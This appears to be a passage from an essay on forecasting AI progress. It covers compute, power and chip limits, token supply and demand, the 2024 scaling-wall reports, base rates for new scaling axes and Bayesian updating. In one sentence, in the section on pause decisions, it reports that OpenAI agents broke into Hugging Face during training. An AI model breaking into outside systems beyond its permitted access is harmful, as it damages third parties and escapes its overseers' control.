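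By this measure, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP looks less certain than the study's conclusion suggests. Epoch AI's full simulation gives large runs better odds because it uses the better of the single-site and multi-site options for power. It also leaves out synthetic data, which could remove the data limit. But the ranges are so wide that the probability of power being the first limit reached was never much above 60%.

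### How the assumptions compare with late 2026

| Assumption | 2024 study | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the computing power of new chips | 1.9x to 2.9x | 2.5x since 2024 |
| Largest single site | 1–5 gigawatts in 2030 | about 1.1 gigawatts by mid-2026 |
| Length of a training run | two to nine months | about two months |
| Share of all AI chips in the largest run | 16–40% | about 2.5% in 2025 |
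| Largest training run in 2026 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on trend | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, largest known |

The study predicted physical supply well. Epoch AI's current figure for chips is within the range the study assumed, and TSMC expanded its packaging capacity faster in 2025 than the 60% a year it had announced. The largest site exceeded the low end of the range for 2030 about four years early.

The study overestimated how much of that supply one run would get. It assumed that the largest developer would control about a third of all AI chips. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, Google owned about a quarter, but its DeepMind unit probably used less than half of Google's chips. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute. Developers also use far more compute for experiments and for serving customers than the study allowed for. A company could still concentrate its chips on one enormous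 run, so the 2.5% figure doesn't refute an estimate of what is feasible. But it means that the largest run in any year depends on developers' priorities as well as on supply.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* updated the forecast in September 2025, extending the same trend to about 10²⁹ FLOP and projecting that the largest runs would need about 10 gigawatts. The new forecast has half the compute of the earlier one but more power, which makes sense if runs stay short. By the conversion above, 10 gigawatts for two months gives almost exactly 10²⁹ FLOP.

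The update also addressed the gap between the growth of training runs, at 4–5x a year, and that of the installed stock of AI chips, at only 2.3x. Runs could grow faster than the stock because they used so little of it. At those rates, the largest run's share of the stock would rise from 2.5% to the earlier study's central assumption of 26% in about three and a half years, by early 2029. If the stock keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the same rise would take nearly six years.

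Construction time could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its 300-megawatt Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical and Meta's 1.5-gigawatt Hyperion site will take four to five. If developers use each site before committing to one ten times larger, compute grows 3.2x a year when each step takes two years and 2.2x when it takes three. This slowdown hadn't clearly happened by late 2026, when the largest sites still went from empty land to operation in under two years.

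### Calculating a crossing date for tokens

Service to customers needs a separate calculation. If supply S grows by a factor gS each year and demand D by a factor gD, demand catches up when S × gS^t equals D × gD^t. Solving for the time t in years gives:

t = ln(S/D) / ln(gD/gS)

The table applies this to the token estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026, with later or hypothetical growth rates in some rows.

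| Supply (billion tokens a second) | Demand (billion tokens a second) | Supply growth | Demand growth | Time to crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3.4x | 10x | 4.5 months |
| 20 | 0.2 | 3.4x | 10x | 4.3 years |
| 6 | 0.2 | 3.4x | 10x | 3.2 years |
| 6 | 4 | 4.6x | 10x | 6.3 months |
| 6 | 4 | 3.4x | 5x | 12.6 months |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.4x | 10x | 1.9 years ago |

If the projection starts at the end of 2025, demand overtakes supply in May 2026 in the first row and in the spring of 2030 in the second. Both rows use the same growth rates, so the whole difference comes from uncertainty about today's supply and demand.

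The second row is also too optimistic because it compares a supply of 20 billion tokens for short requests with an estimated demand of 0.2 billion from software engineers, whose requests are longer. The third row uses the supply for longer requests instead, which makes the crossing more than a year earlier.

The supply and demand estimates also have to be for the same date. The supply estimate is for the last quarter of 2025, but the demand estimate of 4 billion relies on reports from the spring of 2026. If the demand estimate describes late May, supply had grown to nearly 10 billion by then, and the crossing in the first row moves from May 2026 to about March 2027. When demand grows tenfold a year, a five-month mismatch matters as much as a large error in the number of chips.

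Epoch AI estimated demand at current prices, so the crossing date is best interpreted as when a shortage should start to raise the price of a given model. Some customers would then switch to smaller models, so a crossing doesn't mean that requests suddenly go unanswered.

### Why the slowest-growing input may not bind first

A calculator on a Stanford course page uses the rule that total supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. It therefore lists energy as the current bottleneck, with growth of 15% a year, compared with 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for networking and 45% for chip production. The page includes a warning that the calculator is a teaching toy and leaves out links between the inputs, but forecasters can easily make the same mistake in real forecasts.

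The growth rates for energy and chips can't be compared directly, because energy capacity is measured in electricity and chip production in computing. In Epoch AI's 2024 study, computing per watt improves by 28% a year, so 15% more electricity can run 47% more computing, slightly more than the 45% growth in chip production. AI's share of the electricity can also grow. In the same study, total data-centre power rises by 15% a year, but AI's part of it rises by 47%, because AI started with only 3 of the 40 gigawatts.

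The rule also ignores how much spare capacity each input has. Suppose demand for compute grows 4x a year. Existing chips could meet 1.2 times today's demand, and their supply grows 2.5x a year. Existing power could meet five times today's demand, and the amount of computing it can support grows 1.9x a year. By the crossing formula, chips run short in about five months, while power lasts a little over two years despite its slower growth. If both rates continued, power would become the tighter limit only after about five years. The slowest-growing input eventually becomes the tightest limit if nothing can replace it, but most forecasts cover the time before then.

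### Substitution and shared causes

Crossing dates assume that developers keep using inputs in the same proportions, which can be misleading, as the example of power shows. According to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt they draw, while a gas plant costs $900 per kilowatt, or an estimated $2,500 with carbon capture. A developer that paid for its own plants and fuel would have added about 20% to its hardware costs in 2024. By 2030 the extra cost would be about 40%, because chip prices are falling faster than energy efficiency is improving.

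That is affordable for a company short of grid power, and gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but transformers can take up to two years and transmission lines about ten. The study still describes power as more malleable than chip supply, even though it ranks power as the first limit. Both can be true if the ranking applies when utilities follow their existing plans and the comparison with chips reflects what a determined buyer could change.

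Developers can also train for longer instead of adding hardware. Training for six months instead of two triples the compute from the same chips and power. But rivals who start later can use better chips and methods, and may finish with a better model.

Shared causes are harder to handle than substitution, and the most important is money. If investors lost confidence in AI, orders for chips, power and data centres would fall together. Demand might also fall, so none of the projected crossing dates would arrive, but progress would still slow. A forecaster who watches only for shortages would miss this slowdown. *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend.

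### How much slower growth in compute would cost

Reaching a limit seldom stops progress. Epoch AI points out that even if spending on AI hardware stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep increasing for years and new chips would keep improving. How much progress slows depends mainly on how quickly algorithms improve.

Genewein and colleagues divide the yearly growth of effective compute into 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, which multiply to about 11x. If investment stopped growing and the other two factors were unaffected, effective compute would still grow 4.5x a year. But progress in algorithms may depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

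Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around that dependence. It has two parts:

- The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A, so Y = F(AC).
- Algorithms improve through experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A is therefore a fixed multiple, λ/β, of the growth rate of experiment compute.

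If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the two parts combine into:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a fall from 4x a year to 2x counts as a halving. The number γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues inferred that γ was constant because both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates since 2019. A constant γ makes growth in the horizon proportional to growth in compute. They estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI, so the whole multiplier is about 0.89.

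| Growth in compute per year | Growth in time horizon per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.4x | 6.8 months |
| 2x | 1.8x | 13.6 months |
| 1.5x | 1.4x | 23 months |

The first row is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If investment were frozen, compute growth would fall from 3.75x a year to 1.5x, which is 31% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. By the same logic, algorithmic progress would fall from 3x a year to 1.4x. Effective compute would then grow 2.1x a year, instead of the 4.5x expected if algorithmic progress stayed at 3x.

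To estimate actual delays, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported by The Information. In that forecast, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. They compared the resulting horizons with a simple extension of the past trend.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
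| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. A forecast for 2027 would hardly change.

The evidence for the constant γ is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, or 95% after they corrected for unbalanced training. But most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the curve levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When they allowed the returns to diminish, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding researchers to the model makes less difference, since halving the growth of compute then cuts growth in the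 horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The main model in Whitfill and colleagues' paper assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up research without more compute for experiments. If automated researchers turn out to be good substitutes for experiments, a compute slowdown would slow progress much less than the estimates in the table.

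There are already signs that the past trend was too slow a baseline. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling every seven months would bring that to between five and six hours by May 2026. By then METR was warning that its chart was unreliable above 16 hours. The dates of 2029 and 2033 are therefore probably too late. The faster progress also weakens the assumption of steady growth behind the model's main result, unless growth in compute for experiments sped up to match, as it may have done at Anthropic. Harder milestones should still be delayed more than easier ones, because that pattern requires only a slowdown that begins partway along the path.

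### When the limit is a decision

Some limits are decisions by a company or an official to stop work, and these can start and end suddenly. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards.

A short pause of this kind has little effect on the long-run trend. If compute grows 5x a year, a developer that loses two weeks falls about 6% behind, while one that loses six months has less than half the compute it would otherwise have used for its largest run. But the chips it has ordered keep arriving during the pause, so it can make up much of the gap with a larger run afterwards, which it could not do in a real chip shortage.

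In a chart of training compute, a pause and a shortage look alike. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in mid-2026, a year after its release. OpenAI's pauses came too late to explain that gap. It could reflect a shortage of chips, a shift of compute towards experiments and customers, or simply secrecy about newer models. Several other facts would help to tell a pause from a shortage:

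- **The price of renting chips.** A shortage pushes it up. A pause frees chips for other uses, so the price should hold steady or fall.
- **Other developers.** A shortage of memory or wafers affects everyone who buys them, while a voluntary pause may affect one company.
- **The recovery.** Training can resume within days of a decision, but a new factory or power line takes years.

Electricity is the input for which a physical shortage is easiest to confuse with a delay in getting permission, because so much of its supply depends on permission. In the 2024 study, projects waiting for a connection to the American grid had a combined capacity of 1,480 gigawatts, more than all the country's existing power stations, and the average wait had reached five years. Most such projects never go ahead, so the queue greatly overstates future supply, but it shows that supply wasn't being held back by a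 lack of proposed power stations.

A dispute in Pennsylvania is a clearer case. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre, and two utilities tried to hold it to 300, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. If they won, the site would lack 660 megawatts that the plant could physically supply. A regulator that stopped all new grid connections would have the same effect on a larger scale. Analysts who recorded only the slower growth in data-centre power might blame a national shortage of generating capacity and expect new power stations to solve a problem that only a change in the rules could solve.

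A forecast should therefore include decisions as separate scenarios, each with its own probability and length. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a one-year halt to large training runs. The forecast should keep the original date with 80% probability and assign 20% to a date up to a year later, depending on how much the developers could catch up. Moving every date back by 2.4 months, the average delay, would describe neither outcome. If a serious accident could make several companies stop at once, the simulation should also give their pauses a shared cause, just as investment links power and chips.

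## Checking the forecast against past errors and new evidence

Scenarios and probabilities are useful only if a forecaster revises them as evidence arrives and later compares them with what happened. Two episodes from 2024 show how hard this is for AI progress. Many observers mistook a pause in one stage of development for a general limit, and few people connected the public hints that came before a new scaling axis.

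### The stalling reports of November 2024

In November 2024, three news organisations reported within days of one another that larger models were bringing smaller gains. The Information first reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* recounts that, according to OpenAI employees, a new model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at coding. Ilya Sutskever then told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Bloomberg added that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

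The usual explanation was a shortage of good text. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the press reports, Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training. OpenAI had tried synthetic data, but employees said the data made Orion too similar to earlier models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". Amodei also expected scaling to continue, although Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the think tank CFG, accepted that pretraining gains might have plateaued but argued that developers could still make progress through post-training and longer reasoning.

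### What GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). The last column shows o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
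| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but a far cheaper model beat GPT-4.5 on science, mathematics and software repairs. When GPT-4.5 launched, Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) described pretraining as beginning to yield diminishing returns.

These scores can't settle whether that was true, because GPT-4o had benefited from nearly two years of other improvements since GPT-4. A better test compares GPT-4.5's scores with what its extra compute alone should have produced. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a curve to the scores of eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, its scores were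 on or above the curve. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the compute figures are outside estimates and, as one reader pointed out, better post-training could have raised GPT-4.5's scores and hidden weaker returns to pretraining.

The employees' comparison was also unfair because Orion, released as GPT-4.5, was a smaller step up in compute than earlier GPT generations. Epoch AI estimates that each full generation had used about 100 times the compute of the last. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was only half that step on a logarithmic scale, so GPT-4.5 would have looked disappointing beside GPT-4 even if the returns to pretraining hadn't changed.

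GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with a rough example. A developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, it could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Applying those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's stronger coding models. Kourabi and Patel claim that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that post-training alone therefore drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months.

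Chips were also in short supply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next full step after GPT-4, would probably have occupied around half of them for three months, and OpenAI needed those chips for customers and experiments. Its projected spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

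### What OpenAI's loss figures add

In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of its base models' loss (labeled log-perplexity) on code held back from training. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the data points in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large.

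*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the chart to confirm that pretraining still works. Ord suspects that its shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI concedes that it held out only a small amount of code. The chart also may not correct for a change in how GPT-4o splits text into tokens, which would alter the loss per token.

If the figures are roughly right, the 2024 reports described a real pause, during which OpenAI's main models were not getting better at prediction. But the one model with much more pretraining compute did get better, so the pause doesn't show that extra compute had stopped helping. Sutskever's word "plateaued" fits the models that OpenAI kept in service but is a poor description of the returns to pretraining.

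Anthropic's Mythos provides similar evidence. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin attributes its sudden jump in scores mainly to a larger pretraining run, citing rumours that the model has about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous large models.

### Whether a careful reader could have forecast o1

The idea behind inference scaling was public well before September 2024. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex and found that computation during play could replace computation during training. Using ten times more computation in training helped about as much as using 15 times more during play. According to Noam Brown of OpenAI, giving a poker program 20 seconds of computation per hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

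In the summer of 2024, Brown and colleagues' study of repeated sampling and a paper by Snell and colleagues extended the idea to language models. Snell and colleagues reported in August that using inference compute well could let a small model beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

Reuters had also reported on OpenAI's plans, describing a reasoning project called Q* in November 2023 and its successor, Strawberry, in July 2024. That month, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) still placed human reasoning "somewhere on the horizon". OpenAI released o1 two months later.

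By August 2024, a careful reader could therefore have predicted that a leading developer would soon try to sell longer reasoning. Predicting how well it would work was much harder. Most questions put to a language model have no check like the rules that settle who won a game, and GPT-4o gained only four points on the AIME exam from 64 attempts. Longer reasoning also needed reinforcement learning that taught models to use long chains of thought, and the evidence for that was inside OpenAI. A probability of 30–40% for a new axis within a year would have been reasonable, but the public evidence didn't justify near certainty.

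Hindsight makes the case look clearer than it was, because anyone who looks back from o1 will find only the hints that led to it. A fair test would also count the ideas that looked equally promising in 2021 and failed.

### A base rate for new axes

When a forecaster has no specific evidence, past frequency gives a starting point. If n axes appeared in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026, and new ones arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next three years is:

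P = 1 − e^(−3n/14)

| What counts as a new axis since 2012 | n | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | 1 | 19% |
| Pretraining scale and inference compute | 2 | 35% |
| Model size, data, inference compute and RL compute | 4 | 58% |

The answer triples depending on how the axes are counted, even though the facts are the same. Counting four means treating RL and inference compute as separate arrivals, although both became prominent with o1. Counting one means assuming that researchers already understood the returns to larger models and datasets in 2012, eight years before Kaplan and colleagues measured them for language models.

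The choice of period matters just as much. Counting the same two axes from 2020 would raise the chance from 35% to 63%. Even if everyone agreed on two axes in 14 years, two events are so few that they fit a wide range of underlying rates. The 90% interval for the rate gives a chance of anywhere from 7% to 74%.

A forecaster can reasonably start from the base rate of roughly 35%, note which axes that figure counts, and adjust it for evidence about particular candidates. The base rate mainly guards against assuming that the list of axes is complete or that a new one always turns up in time.

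### Panels, markets, surveys and trends

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Those dates can't be scored yet, but shorter-term forecasts can. The institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

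In July 2026, Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Part of the gap of 15 years or more between the two forecasts comes from definitions. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Neither forecast covers which input will drive progress, so a forecaster can use them to estimate a rough range of dates but not to rank the six candidates.

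Surveys of people close to the work pick up changes quickly but also exaggerate them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers about Mythos. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the researchers. Individual opinions can also change quickly. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and compared them to a powerful alien tool two months later.

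Extending past trends has predicted the size of gains better than their cause. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend in benchmark records as of September 2024, they slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) notes that METR's time horizon grew smoothly while the source of the gains probably shifted from pretraining to RL. The trend is the best starting point for forecasts one or two years ahead, but forecasters looking further ahead have to adjust it for shortages that past data can't reveal.

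Redwood Research's essay also sets a good example for later checking by listing its open questions. One was whether pretraining had stopped yielding returns, or GPT-4.5 had too little extra compute and too little RL. OpenAI's loss figures now favour the second answer. Another was whether progress would slow once RL had used up the available compute, which remains open. By contrast, Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 can't be scored unless OpenAI publishes both figures.

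Wiblin's review of his own forecasts is a good example of how to correct one. In January 2026 he argued that more than half of AI's gains in 2025 might have come from inference compute, and that this reliance would soon make AI too expensive. By July he had partly withdrawn the argument, after Redwood Research found that as METR's tasks grew longer, the cost of completing them with AI stayed at about 3% of the cost of human labour. That finding comes from one analysis of one benchmark. It may be compatible with Ord's much higher figures for the hourly cost of AI, which apply near the limit of what each model can do.

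Two well-known predictions remain untested. Ord expects progress to slow slightly in 2026 and appreciably from 2027, as cheap ways to scale up RL run out. An ECI record well below 179 at the end of 2027 would support him. He also expects that developers could keep some benchmark scores rising by spending more on inference, so a fair test has to limit that spending.

Sutskever's claim is harder to score. He now says AI development has gone "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. He now dates the age of scaling to 2020 to 2025, but in 2024 he told Reuters that it was the 2010s. The claim could be scored if it had a date and an outcome, such as a record-setting model by 2030 that relies on a learning method nobody was scaling in 2025.

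The idea that scaling is running out has also returned. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the latest edition of Stanford's long-running study of AI describes scaling as hitting limits. It came out the same month as OpenAI's loss figures.

### One update, worked through

The 2024 reports can show how far evidence should move a forecast. Take the hypothesis that ten times more pretraining compute had come to bring less than half the gain that the earlier trend implied. Suppose a forecaster gave this a 20% chance beforehand, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule is:

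new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance if it is false)

If returns had collapsed, reports of disappointing models would have been very likely, say 90%. Without a collapse, the chance of such reports would still have been perhaps 30%, because large runs often suffer from delays, faulty hardware and bad data. The reports were therefore three times as likely if returns had collapsed, which raises the odds of a collapse from 0.25 to 0.75 and the probability from 20% to 43%.

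The stories in The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg overlapped, since two of them covered the same disappointing model at OpenAI. A forecaster who treated them as three independent pieces of evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by 3 three times and reach 87%.

GPT-4.5 came next, and its scores were about on trend. Better post-training could have produced that result even after a collapse in returns, so the result might have a 25% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 75% chance if it is false. The odds then fall back to 0.25 and the probability to 20%. OpenAI's loss figures are stronger evidence, perhaps 4 to 1 against the hypothesis, but not 20 to 1 while Ord's objection is unanswered. A ratio of 4 to 1 lowers the probability to about 6%.

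Forecasters can score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the hypothesis was false, as now seems likely, the 43% forecast scores 0.18 and the 87% forecast scores 0.76.

A single result is weak evidence of which forecaster has the better method. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a new axis within three years at 19% and another puts it at 58%. If none appears, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.34. But the first gave that outcome an 81% chance and the second gave it 42%, so the result favours the first forecaster's method by only about 2 to 1. Because new axes are rare, forecasters need many questions that resolve sooner, such as ones on chip sales or benchmark scores, to build up a record.

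### What to watch for each candidate

The factors in this table multiply or divide the odds that a candidate will be a major source of gains through 2029. Multiplying by 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, and dividing by 3 lowers it to 25%. The factors are judgements, and they are larger where a result would be hard to explain any other way.

| Candidate | What to watch | Where and how often | Reading and effect on the odds |
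|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data selection | Yearly compute saving when old and new recipes and data are compared at 10²¹ FLOP or more | Research papers and Epoch AI's software-progress page, irregular | 3x or more: × 3. Below 1.5x: ÷ 2 |
| Synthetic data | Data efficiency with 1,000 synthetic tokens per real token | Research papers, irregular | Still rising: × 4. Flat near 1.8x: ÷ 4 |
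| Reinforcement learning | Scores at a fixed answer length once RL compute exceeds pretraining compute | Developers' technical reports, with some releases | Still rising: × 3. Flat: ÷ 3 |
| Agents | Cost of a completed task as a share of human pay | Analyses of METR's data, irregular | Below 10% after tasks grow fourfold: × 2. Above 50%: ÷ 3 |
| Hardware | Computing power of AI chips sold, and rental prices | Epoch AI's estimates, quarterly | 2.5x a year or more: × 1.5. Below 2x for two quarters while rents rise: ÷ 3 |
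| Automated research | Growth of the record ECI score, all developers | Epoch AI, after major releases | Above 20 points over a year: × 2. Below 14: ÷ 1.5 |

*AI software progress* collects Epoch AI's work on the first and last rows. The factor for automated research is modest because a larger pretraining run can also raise the ECI. If chip sales slow while rental prices fall, demand has weakened, and the forecaster should lower the investment forecast instead.

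Readings over short periods can mislead. After Mythos appeared, Todd named in advance several signs of acceleration, including an 80% time horizon of around six hours for Mythos, further releases above the ECI trend and rising chip rents. Rents kept rising, and by July an hour on an old H100 cost 50% more than in December. But according to Wiblin, the next Claude model returned to the earlier rate of progress on Anthropic's own index. In November, with data from more models, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been growing nearly twice as fast as before. A forecaster who applied the full factor after each release would have raised the forecast, lowered it and raised it again within eight months, so the table requires a year of ECI data.

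### Common errors and how to spot them

A saturated benchmark can make steady progress look like a halt. GDPval, OpenAI's set of office tasks from 44 occupations, came out in September 2025, when the best models beat professionals on about 40% of tasks. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, so further improvement will barely change the score. Part of the rise may not be real, because the graders had changed from people to AI models. The warning signs of saturation are scores bunched near the maximum and error ranges that widen with each new model.

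Signs of selective disclosure include missing numbers on an axis and missing counts of failed attempts. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but didn't reveal how much compute it had used on failed attempts at other open problems. A developer's reasons for publishing results also matter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss figures to support a proposal for common limits on how far developers push pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game such a measure, since a very capable model needn't predict every kind of text well.

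GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI was spending more on compute than ever. Reading the smaller run as the end of scaling is the standard example of mistaking reallocated compute for a limit. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* points out that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a small shift between uses can considerably change the size of the largest run. Before concluding that an input has run out, a forecaster should check whether the total amount has fallen or only the amount going to one use.

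Forecasters can most easily count a gain twice when it has two names. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved some benchmarks about as much as the Transformer had. A forecaster might record this as a tenfold compute multiplier under better algorithms, then count the growth in RL compute that produced it as a separate factor. The sign of double counting is that the separate factors multiply to more than the measured total.

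The same error can affect evidence. Todd contrasted two readings of Mythos, which was on trend on Epoch AI's index but ahead of trend on Anthropic's. A reader pointed out that the Epoch reading was only a conversion of Anthropic's data, so the two readings amounted to one measurement.
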